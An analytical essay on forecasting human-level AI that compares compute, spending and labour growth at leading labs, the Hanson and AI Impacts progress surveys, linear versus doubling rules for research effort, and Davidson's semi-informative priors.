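Better algorithms are a result of research. If a laboratory keeps the same staff and chips for a year and finds a training method that needs a third as much computing, its quality-adjusted output from training triples, though its effort has not increased. If a forecaster used 2,290 percent as the growth rate in the formula for cumulative effort, all past work on AI would equal about 16 days of work at the present level. Using the growth rate of raw computing capacity instead gives nearly six months, and using the growth rate of spending gives about eight months.

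The 2,290 percent figure is also a fragile measure of output. It would fall to about 1,800 percent if two-thirds of computing, rather than half, went to research. It also depends on prices, so a change in profit margins could look like a change in technology. Korinek and McKelvey assume stable margins but acknowledge that they have little information about them. They also accept that higher test scores may not bring proportional economic value.

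### Training runs and everything else

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. At that central rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. These figures are mostly estimates by outsiders, and they have become harder to produce as AI companies have grown more secretive.

Training compute covers only the run that produces a finished model. Researchers also use computing to test ideas, most of which never reach a product, and companies need computing to answer users' requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (9 September 2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A forecaster who counts only the training compute of published models therefore misses most of the computing used to develop them.

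OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The capacity used for research grew more slowly, because research's share of the total fell.

Anthropic's share moved in the opposite direction. Its registration statement does not break down computing by use, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated limits from the published costs. Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 2.38 billion went on paying customers and at most 640 million on free users, which leaves at least 5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

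| Laboratory | Period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | more than half, mostly experiments | less than half |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic | first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

Changes in the share of computing used for research can make research computing grow much faster or slower than the total. If a laboratory's computing quadruples while the research share falls from two-thirds to a half, computing for research only triples. At Anthropic, total spending on computing rose 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the part for research, training and internal use rose about fivefold. Korinek and McKelvey assumed an equal split, which is reasonable for OpenAI in 2025 but gives research too small a share for Anthropic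 in 2026.

### Labour and computing at Anthropic

Anthropic's filings also let us compare a leading laboratory's spending on staff and computing. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that personnel cost $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers the amended filing of 2 November, reports that spending on computing and infrastructure over the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, while headcount grew by about 170 percent in a year. Third-quarter figures can be calculated by subtracting the first-half totals from the nine-month totals.

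| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at the end of the quarter | about 2,000 | about 5,300 | 2.7-fold |
| Personnel costs, billion dollars | 0.49 | 1.71 | 3.5-fold |
| Computing and infrastructure, billion dollars | about 2.0 | about 9.8 | 4.8-fold |
| Computing dollars per dollar of personnel costs | 4.2 | 5.7 | 1.4-fold |

Spending on computing per employee rose by nearly 80 percent in one year. If a dollar also bought 30 percent more computing, as in Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, physical computing power per employee rose about 2.3-fold.

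The personnel figures understate what Anthropic pays its staff, because the accounts leave out some stock awards until the share sale is complete. Stock already makes up nearly two-thirds of personnel costs in the latest quarter. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that a sale completed on 30 June would have added 2.9 billion dollars for work already done. Adding all of that to personnel costs for the first nine months of 2026 raises them from 4.8 to 7.7 billion dollars, still less than half of the about 18.8 billion spent on computing.

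The gap is wider over a longer period. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at 433 million dollars in 2023 and close to 40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about a 90-fold increase. Its staff grew about 28-fold over the same period, using the midpoint of 85 and 300 employees for 2023. OpenAI's computing also grew faster than its staff. Its computing grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, while *Trends in economic inputs to AI* puts its staff growth at twofold a year, or fourfold over two years.

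The computing used in a leading training run, growing fivefold a year, increases about 3,000-fold in five years, while the number of papers across the field, growing 8.8 percent a year, increases 1.5-fold. Most AI researchers never work on such a run, so this comparison exaggerates the change in the computing available to a typical researcher. But researchers at the leading laboratories have been getting far more computing each year since 2020, so some of the progress that a forecaster credits to the growing number of researchers may be due to computing.

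### How much of the economy AI spending could take

World output was 118 trillion dollars in 2025, according to World Bank figures in Mint. Korinek and McKelvey's figure for computing in the United States, 219 billion dollars, is 0.19 percent of that. If this amount kept growing at 142 percent a year while the world economy grew 3 percent a year, it would pass 1 percent of world output in 2027 and 10 percent in 2030. By 2033 it would be larger than the world economy. Inflation of a few percent a year would barely change these dates.

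Capital spending has grown more slowly from a higher starting point. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly 700 billion dollars on AI in 2026, including some on leases, power contracts and upkeep. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than a trillion dollars for 2027. An increase from 700 billion to a trillion would be 43 percent.

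| Spending | Starting level, billion dollars a year | Share of world output | Growth per year | Passes 1% | Passes 10% | Passes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing in the United States | 219 in 2025 | 0.19% | 142% | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | 700 in 2026 | 0.58% | 43% | 2028 | 2035 | 2042 |
| Anthropic's computing | 40 in late 2026 | 0.03% | 300% | 2029 | 2031 | 2032 |

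The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice, because cloud companies build data centres and then rent them to laboratories such as Anthropic. The spending in the last column is impossible and that in the column before it nearly impossible, because a tenth of world output is more than most governments could raise for any purpose except war. Spending on AI computing can keep growing at its 2024 and 2025 rate for only a few more years.

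Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in AI computing. Anthropic has already committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to future computing and infrastructure. The cloud companies have less room to increase spending. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five of them would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings.

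One laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while if the laboratory takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's stock about threefold. At those rates OpenAI's share doubles every two and a half years, which cannot continue for long. Epoch AI thinks that speeding up the world's chip production to match OpenAI's growth would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

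Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, nearly all further growth in computing power has to come from cheaper computation. If performance per dollar rises by 49 percent a year and spending by 3 percent, computing power grows by about 53 percent a year. A fivefold increase in training compute, which has recently taken one year, would then take nearly four.

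## Turning past growth into a total of labour

The growth of labour, computing power and spending shows how much has gone into AI research. To estimate how much more labour human-level AI (HLAI) will take, a forecaster also needs to estimate how far past work has brought the field. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares two surveys that asked researchers about this progress. Extrapolating the two sets of answers in the same way gives dates for human-level AI more than three centuries apart.

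### Hanson's survey

The older survey began in August 2012, just after Hanson had attended a conference on probability in AI. The most impressive system he saw there wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges found 27 percent of the sentences true and thought that 8 percent described an important event in the clip. Hanson considered this a good result for such a hard problem. He guessed that, in the areas he knew best, AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance between its level twenty years earlier and human-level ability, and he had noticed no acceleration.

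A few others at the conference who had worked in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to experts he met elsewhere, about 15 people in all.

| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robin Hanson | Probability | 5–10% | none noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | none noticed |
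| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | none noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | past human level at the start | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | about 5% | slower |
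| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | – |

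Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, to avoid the bias of drawing its boundaries in hindsight around whatever had gone well. All four reports of faster progress date from 2014 or later, so the impression of a steady pace comes from the earliest answers.

Hanson turned such an answer into a timeline by dividing twenty years by the share of the distance covered. An answer of 5 percent gives 400 years for the whole distance and 10 percent gives 200, hence his "two to four centuries".

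### Why the two surveys disagree

AI Impacts applied the same division to every answer and took the median, which for Hanson's sample was 372 years from 2020. For example, a typical answer of 5 percent, given in 2012, implies a total of 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020, leaving 372.

In the other survey, run in 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. The 107 usable answers imply a median of 36 years from 2020 to reach human-level ability, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample.

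| Respondents | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 36 | 2056 |
| Answered for machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Answered for a narrower field | 44 | 2064 |
| At least 20 years in their field (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| Less than 10 years (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |

Experience explains part of the gap, because Hanson asked only people with twenty years of it. The figure of 142 years comes from only eight people, but the median also rises with experience in the larger groups. People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a date 12 years earlier than those who answered for its separate branches, although the whole field should reach human level no earlier than its branches do.

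AI Impacts assumed, for simplicity, that the average pace of the past continues and that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. Both assumptions are doubtful. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their field was accelerating, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample who gave a view on pace. If acceleration continues, the estimated dates are too late. They could also be too early, because human-level AI may need a field that does not exist yet.

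The 2016 survey also asked directly for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of reaching human level, and the median answer was again 2056. Hanson distrusts such direct answers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people think about distant, abstract events using simple theories that neglect the messy details, while someone who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years knows which are still unsolved. He pointed out that respondents gave much later dates for when most people would lose their jobs than for when computers could do nearly everything, although cheaper machines should make the job losses follow quickly.

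That inconsistency persists. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey that AI Impacts took in December 2024, gives a median of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. A gap of 56 years between such similar events is a good reason for caution about direct answers, but it doesn't show that estimates of the share of the distance covered are any better.

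Hanson qualified his method, telling AI Impacts that past experience is a guide only while the field's problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar.

### Twenty doublings of the economy

Hanson also converted his estimate from centuries into doublings of the world economy. He needed the conversion for his book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. He expects ems to arrive before anyone writes human-level AI in the usual way. Some critics agreed but objected that ordinary AI would follow within hours, making the era of ems too short to be worth a book.

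In one version of their argument, a million emulated researchers would each be a hundred times as good as the average researcher and run a million times as fast as a person. Together they would work a hundred billion times as fast as a thousand ordinary researchers and make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second.

Hanson measured the remaining progress in economic doublings instead of years. He argued that economies grow mainly through innovation, so if AI keeps its place relative to other kinds of innovation, its progress should track economic growth. He assumed that the economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries is twenty doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. An em economy might double every month, which would put ordinary AI only ten calendar months away. But ems would run so fast that each could fit a career of a century or more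 into one doubling, so they would experience at least a thousand years before ordinary AI caught up.

He conceded to his critics that ems could study brains in detail, but even if that made AI research advance twice as fast relative to everything else, five doublings and five centuries of em history would remain. He also thought that adding researchers to a field brings diminishing returns, so a million fast ems would achieve far less than one might expect from their number.

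A doubling every fifteen years means growth of 4.7 percent a year. At the 3.1 percent the IMF expects for 2026, three centuries contain about 13 doublings rather than 20. More seriously, the conversion ties AI's progress to the growth of the whole economy, while the labour in AI research has grown faster. If progress depends on the work done in the field itself, the relevant doublings are those of cumulative research effort, and there are many more of them.

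### Two rules

Two simple rules relate labour to progress, though real research need not follow either. Under the linear rule, every researcher-year produces the same amount of progress. Under the doubling rule, every doubling of cumulative effort produces the same amount of progress, however many researcher-years it takes.

Let *p* be the share of the distance covered in some past period, *L* the labour done in that period, *K*₀ the cumulative effort at its start and *K*₁ the cumulative effort now. The labour that remains under the linear rule is

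$$R_{\text{linear}}=L\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

and under the doubling rule it is

$$R_{\text{doubling}}=K_1\left[\left(\frac{K_1}{K_0}\right)^{(1-p)/p}-1\right]$$

If a field has covered a tenth of the distance, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 9. The linear rule then multiplies the past labour by 9, while the doubling rule raises the past growth factor to the ninth power.

Hanson's division of years corresponds to the doubling rule, because when effort grows at a steady rate, equal progress per doubling is also equal progress per year. If labour drives progress, anyone who divides twenty years by 5 percent is therefore assuming that the labour needed for the same yearly advance grows at the same rate as effort, and that the labour force will keep growing at its old rate for centuries.

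### An invented example

Suppose that a field now employs 100,000 researchers, that its effort has always grown continuously at 20 percent a year, and that it has covered 10 percent of the distance to human-level AI in the last twenty years. These numbers are invented. Because growth compounds continuously, effort rises by 22 percent from one year to the next. Cumulative effort is exactly 100,000 divided by 0.2, or 500,000 researcher-years, of which about 491,000 fall in the last twenty years.

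Under the linear rule, the remaining nine-tenths of the distance takes nine times as much labour as the first tenth, or about 4.4 million researcher-years. At its present size, the field would need 44 years to do that much work. If effort keeps growing at 20 percent a year, the field finishes in a little over 11 years, with just under a million researchers. If growth falls to 3 percent a year now, it takes 28 years.

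Cumulative effort was about 9,200 researcher-years twenty years ago and has since grown 55-fold, while AI covered a tenth of the distance to human level. Under the doubling rule, each further tenth therefore requires another 55-fold increase. The next tenth takes 27 million researcher-years, the one after it 1.5 billion, and all nine remaining tenths about 2 × 10²¹. Even if all 8 billion people in the world worked full-time on AI research, supplying that labour would take them about 270 billion years.

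Now suppose the field reached its present 100,000 researchers by growing at only 3 percent a year, and also covered a tenth of the distance in the last twenty years.

| | Past growth of 20% | Past growth of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative effort today, researcher-years | 500,000 | 3.3 million |
| Labour in the last 20 years | 491,000 | 1.5 million |
| Growth of cumulative effort in those 20 years | 55-fold | 1.8-fold |
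| Labour remaining, linear rule | 4.4 million | 13.5 million |
| Labour remaining, doubling rule | 2 × 10²¹ | 735 million |

Compared with slow past growth, fast past growth cuts the remaining labour by two-thirds under the linear rule and multiplies it about three trillion times under the doubling rule. In the fast-growing field, a tenth of the distance took few researcher-years, which implies less remaining labour if progress depends on researcher-years. But it also took nearly six doublings of cumulative effort, compared with less than one in the slow-growing field, which implies far more remaining labour if progress depends on doublings.

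The doubling rule is also extremely sensitive to the estimate of how much of the distance has been covered. If the fast-growing field has covered 5 percent instead of 10, the linear rule gives 9.3 million researcher-years, about twice as many as before, while the doubling rule gives 5 × 10³⁸. Experts who are unsure whether the answer is 5 or 10 percent, as Hanson was, cannot get a usable total of labour from this rule.

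None of this is visible in calendar dates. If growth continues at its past rate, the doubling rule gives 180 years in both columns, the same as dividing 20 years by a tenth and subtracting the 20 years already past. But the fast-growing field would have 4 × 10²⁰ researchers by the end of those 180 years. With a ceiling of 10 million researchers, growth at 20 percent stops after 23 years, when the field has covered a little over a fifth of the distance. At 10 million researcher-years a year, the next tenth of the distance takes another 270 years.

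### The same answers under the linear rule

The experts' percentages alone do not put human-level AI centuries away. Take 8 percent a year, about the long-run growth rate of AI papers, as the growth of research effort from well before 1992 onwards, and assume that it continues. The typical answers of 2012 then give these results:

| Answer given in 2012 | Covered by 2026, doubling rule | Human level, doubling rule | Covered by 2026, linear rule | Human level, linear rule |
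|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in twenty years | 8.5% | 2392 | 17% | 2048 |
| 10% in twenty years | 17% | 2192 | 35% | 2039 |

The same answer of 5 percent yields 2392 or 2048, depending on the rule. The later date is the median that AI Impacts calculated for Hanson's sample, and the earlier one is close to the dates AI researchers give when asked directly. The linear dates would move by several years if effort had grown at 7 or 9 percent, which is a small change compared with the gap of more than three centuries between the two rules.

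The surveys contain some evidence for the doubling rule over the linear rule. If effort grows at 8 percent a year, the second decade of a twenty-year career contains more than twice as much research labour as the first. Under the linear rule, it should also contain more than twice as much progress, and an attentive researcher would probably notice. Hanson, Mitchell and Shanahan noticed no such increase in 2012.

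The 2016 survey fits the linear rule better. Most of its respondents reported acceleration, and the effect of experience is roughly what that rule predicts. In the invented field with 20 percent growth, a researcher with twenty years' experience has seen 10 percent of the distance covered and extrapolates to 180 more years. A colleague with ten years' experience has seen 8.9 percent of the distance that remained when she started, because most of the work is recent, and extrapolates to 102 years. Someone with five years' experience gets 70. Under the doubling rule, all three would get 180.

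In the survey, the medians fall from 142 years for the most experienced group to 24 for the least experienced. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may be recent, or that newcomers may overrate what they have seen. These data cannot rule out the second explanation. Even if progress did accelerate, growing labour may not have been the reason, because researchers also gained much more computing power.

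### The objection from computing power

Xu and Shulman argued against Hanson's forecast by examining its implications for computing. They began with an investment that starts at one dollar and grows by 10 percent a year. It takes 217 years to reach a billion dollars and only 24 more to reach ten billion. If an investor with a billion dollars assumes she is a tenth of the way to ten billion and multiplies the elapsed time by ten, she will expect the total time to be over 2,000 years instead of about 241. Extrapolation works only on a scale where progress is steady, which for exponentially growing money is a logarithmic scale.

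They then asked what another 372 years of business as usual would involve. If the world economy grows at 3.5 percent a year for that long, spending on the largest training run rises by a factor of about 10⁵. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much. Together these give a 10⁵³-fold increase in computing power, compared with a roughly thousandfold increase in the computing power available for AI in the twenty years before Hanson's survey. GPT-3, the leading language model when they wrote, took about 10²³ operations to train, so the largest training run at the end of the period would use about 10⁷⁶ operations.

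Xu and Shulman consider this absurd, because it is vastly more computation than they think evolution needed to produce human brains. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could not power it, even if computers used the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information at room temperature. They acknowledge that the extrapolation exceeds physical limits and count this as a reason to reject it. The 142 years from the experienced group in the 2016 survey lead to 10⁴³ operations, which they call more arguable but still extremely high.

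They conclude that people's sense of progress must speed up as the inputs grow, and that much of the apparent distance to human level is covered in the last few factors of ten. They draw an analogy with chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99 percent of evolutionary time had passed and have brains more than a tenth the size of ours. Most people would probably still rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human level.

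This argument concerns computing power only. Xu and Shulman did not estimate researcher-years, and the 2 × 10²¹ above was calculated for a hypothetical field. The labour figure is also a weaker proof of absurdity, because evolution gives a rough idea of how much computation is enough to produce intelligence but sets no similar limit on research labour. The labour figure is hard to believe because it combines a very large requirement with a rule that nobody has tested over anything like 52 doublings.

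Hanson could reply that human-level AI does need many more factors of ten in computing power. He has counted the remaining distance in doublings, and he has suggested that better algorithms depend on better hardware, because researchers can explore many ideas only once they have the machines to run them. This reply is a guess, because Xu and Shulman sent him a draft and got no response.

That answer would undermine his forecast of two to four centuries. If human-level AI needs 10⁵³ times more computing power, and physics forbids anything close to that, he should forecast that this route will never get there. The calendar dates assume that exponential growth continues all the way, so a forecaster who believes the doubling rule cannot also rely on them.

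### How the estimates look in 2026

Hanson's respondents answered just before or during the surge in the field's computing power and spending. Hanson treated past progress as a guide only if the field stayed in a similar regime. By that condition, the pace of 1992 to 2012 stopped being a good guide soon after he asked.

When asked directly, researchers now forecast human-level AI much sooner than they used to. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The respondents gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. By December 2024 the date was 2042, according to Portfolio. In the eight years from 2016 to 2024, the median forecast went from 45 years away to 18. Only about a tenth of the people invited to the latest survey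 replied, and it probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates from a panel questioned in April and May. Its median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Without that condition, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is between 2050 and 2065. The panel's definition covers only non-physical work, so AGI would not require human-level robots.

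All these dates are opinions, and recent opinions have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it less. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

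The extrapolation from 2012 looks poor against this record. It put a typical field at 8.5 to 17 percent of the way to human level by now. Cardie's answer for natural language processing was higher, at 20 percent in twenty years, but extrapolating it by calendar time still gives only 33 percent by 2026. That seems too low for systems that write working software from a description in plain English and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Under the linear rule with 8 percent growth, Cardie's answer gives 64 percent, which is easier to believe, though no one has a scale on which to check it.

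Robotics may fit the old estimates better. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January that AI was still "way off" human physical abilities and that AGI was five to ten years away. A few months later Hassabis gave a date of about 2030 for AGI. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's optimism, prefers the slower forecast and expects no AGI this decade, but even five to ten years is far less than two centuries.

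Steady doublings can look like slow progress for a long time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. At the start of 2026, the best measured model succeeded about half the time at five-hour tasks, and that length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Suppose the goal were a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Five hours is 0.25% of that, and a forecaster who extrapolated six years of progress in a straight line would expect to wait about 2,400 years. If the length kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach 2,000 hours in less than nine doublings, or about five years.

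The trend may not hold, and being able to complete a year-long programming task is not the same as human-level AI. But within weeks of making her forecasts for 2026, Cotra thought they were much too conservative, after a new model reached a task length of about 12 hours. That estimate has a wide margin of error because the tests contain few tasks that long.

Counting in doublings was therefore not the mistake in Hanson's forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 forecast by Cotra that also measured progress in factors of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. Progress since then has followed that measure well, but the essay says her central date in the 2050s now looks too late. She had estimated the distance to human-level AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, which left far fewer factors of ten to go than Hanson's percentages did.

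Todd admits to a similar mistake. He had not fully realised that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Hanson's respondents may have made the same error. If an expert said 5 percent because machines performed about a twentieth as well as people, a little over four doublings of performance remained. If she meant that a twentieth of the necessary doublings had taken place, nineteen-twentieths of them remained. The question did not specify a scale, so we cannot tell which she meant, and the difference is large enough to outweigh any error in the growth of research effort. Davidson's forecast avoids the problem because it does not need an estimate of the distance.

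## Treating each increase in effort as another chance of success

Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956. Once a year she learns how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used and whether anyone has built human-level AI. She never sees an AI system, so she cannot judge how far the field has come. Davidson calculates how likely she should think human-level AI is by a given date. Starting from the end of 2020, his central estimates are 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

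He treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing human-level AI. Every failure is a reason to think the chance is lower than it seemed.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives a probability of 1, even after only three days. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's study, points out that the same division always gives a chance of zero for a technology that nobody has built.

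Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next try will succeed by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three sunrises in three days, the chance of a fourth is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent. The rule follows from assuming that the chance is the same every day and that, before any evidence, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing human-level AI, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for 2021. If 2021 also passes without success, the chance for the next year drops to 1 in 67, and so on. The chance of no success in the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which equals 65/81, so the chance of success by the end of 2036 is about 20 percent.

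Davidson thinks this is too high. By the same rule, the people at the Dartmouth conference should have expected a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years becomes 99 percent.

### The four inputs

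Davidson generalises the rule by letting the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance she gives the first attempt. The number of virtual successes determines how firmly she holds to that estimate as failures accumulate. The start date determines which failures count, and the definition of a trial determines how many there have been. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

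$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

where 1/*N* is the first-trial probability and *v* is the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

Davidson's central first-trial probability for a calendar year of research is 1/300, within a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. With one virtual success, 1/300 means a 25 percent chance of success within 100 years and a 50 percent chance within 299. He based it on 11 ambitious goals that scientific and technical fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also considered how often technology transforms work and society, which suggested a chance below 1/130 a year, and how long famous mathematical conjectures had stayed open, which suggested about 1/170. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. The first-trial probability affects his results more than any other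 input.

Virtual successes matter less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. With one virtual success the estimate falls to 1/200, with ten it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1/1100. Davidson finds the first of these the most reasonable and uses one virtual success in most of his calculations. The chance that at least one of the next *m* trials succeeds is then

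$$\frac{m}{(N-1)+n+m}$$

For calendar years starting in 1956, this is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent by 2036.

### Where growth enters

Davidson's second definition treats each 1 percent rise in cumulative researcher-years as a trial, whereas the calendar-year definition counts each year as one trial however many people work on AI. A doubling of cumulative effort contains about 70 of these 1 percent trials, because 1.01 to the 70th power is about 2. They take 3.8 years if cumulative effort grows 20 percent a year, and 23 years if it grows 3 percent a year.

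Davidson sets the first-trial probability for this definition by assuming that 1/300 a year is right for a field growing at a typical rate. He takes the typical rate to be 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research and development. A year of such growth contains 4.2 trials, so the first trial has about a 1 in 1,270 chance of success. He assumes that AI research has grown faster, at 11 percent a year based on the number of papers, so it gets more trials each year.

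The table keeps these inputs and varies only the growth of AI research. The final column gives Davidson's results, and the others follow from his formula.

| Growth per year | Trials per year | Failed trials, 1956–2020 | Chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0 | 190 | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 7% | 6.8 | 435 | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 10.5 | 671 | 3.5% | 7.9% |
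| 16% | 14.9 | 955 | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 19.2 | 1,226 | 2.7% | 11% |

If research effort has grown quickly, more doublings have already passed without success, so the next one is less likely to succeed. But the doublings also come sooner, and over sixteen years this effect is larger. Growth that is seven times as fast makes human-level AI by 2036 about three and a half times as likely.

### Why he counts percentages

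Davidson derives this definition from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\dot A=\delta L A^{\phi}$$

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *Ȧ* is its rate of improvement, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect researchers' productivity. Past discoveries raise productivity if φ is positive and lower it if φ is negative, because the easy discoveries have already been made. If φ is below 1, adding up the improvements over time makes *A* proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). A 1 percent rise in cumulative effort then always improves the technology by the same percentage, about 2 percent if φ is 0.5.

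There is good evidence that φ is below 1. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1, the rate of improvement should have risen with the number of researchers.

Davidson needs a second assumption, that every 1 percent improvement in the technology has the same chance of producing human-level AI. He has no data for this. He defends it by saying that his uncertainty about the required effort spans many factors of ten, and that impressive breakthroughs don't seem to him to become more frequent with each successive 1 percent of progress.

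Davidson's result depends heavily on this choice. He also considered treating every researcher-year as a trial, which is the counterpart of the linear rule. If the chance of success in the first century of typical growth is 25 percent, as in his central case, and research then grows at 11 percent, this alternative puts the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at 73 percent instead of 8 percent. He rejected it because it concentrates the probability in a few decades, and because a forecaster who used it would be as confident about next year after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort as she had been before. The rejection is reasonable for someone as unsure of the difficulty as he is.

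### Trials defined by computing power

Davidson's third definition counts each 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest training run as a trial. He assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036 and then halve every two and a half years. The largest training run in 2020 cost about $4.6 million. In his central projection, the cost of the largest run rises to $1 billion by 2036 and then stays there. His cautious and aggressive projections use $100 million and $100 billion instead.

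Davidson then needed a rate for converting between computing and labour. An OpenAI study had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. At 11 percent annual growth, cumulative research effort doubles about once in that time, so he counted one doubling of research labour as equal to about five doublings of training compute. This gives a 7 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036 with cautious spending and 13 percent with aggressive spending.

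His central figure for computing is higher, at 15 percent, because he averaged this method with three based on biology. One gives a 50 percent chance of success by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, which he estimated at 10²⁴ operations. Another uses the computation that animal nervous systems performed throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations.

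| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year, by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years, by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute, by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
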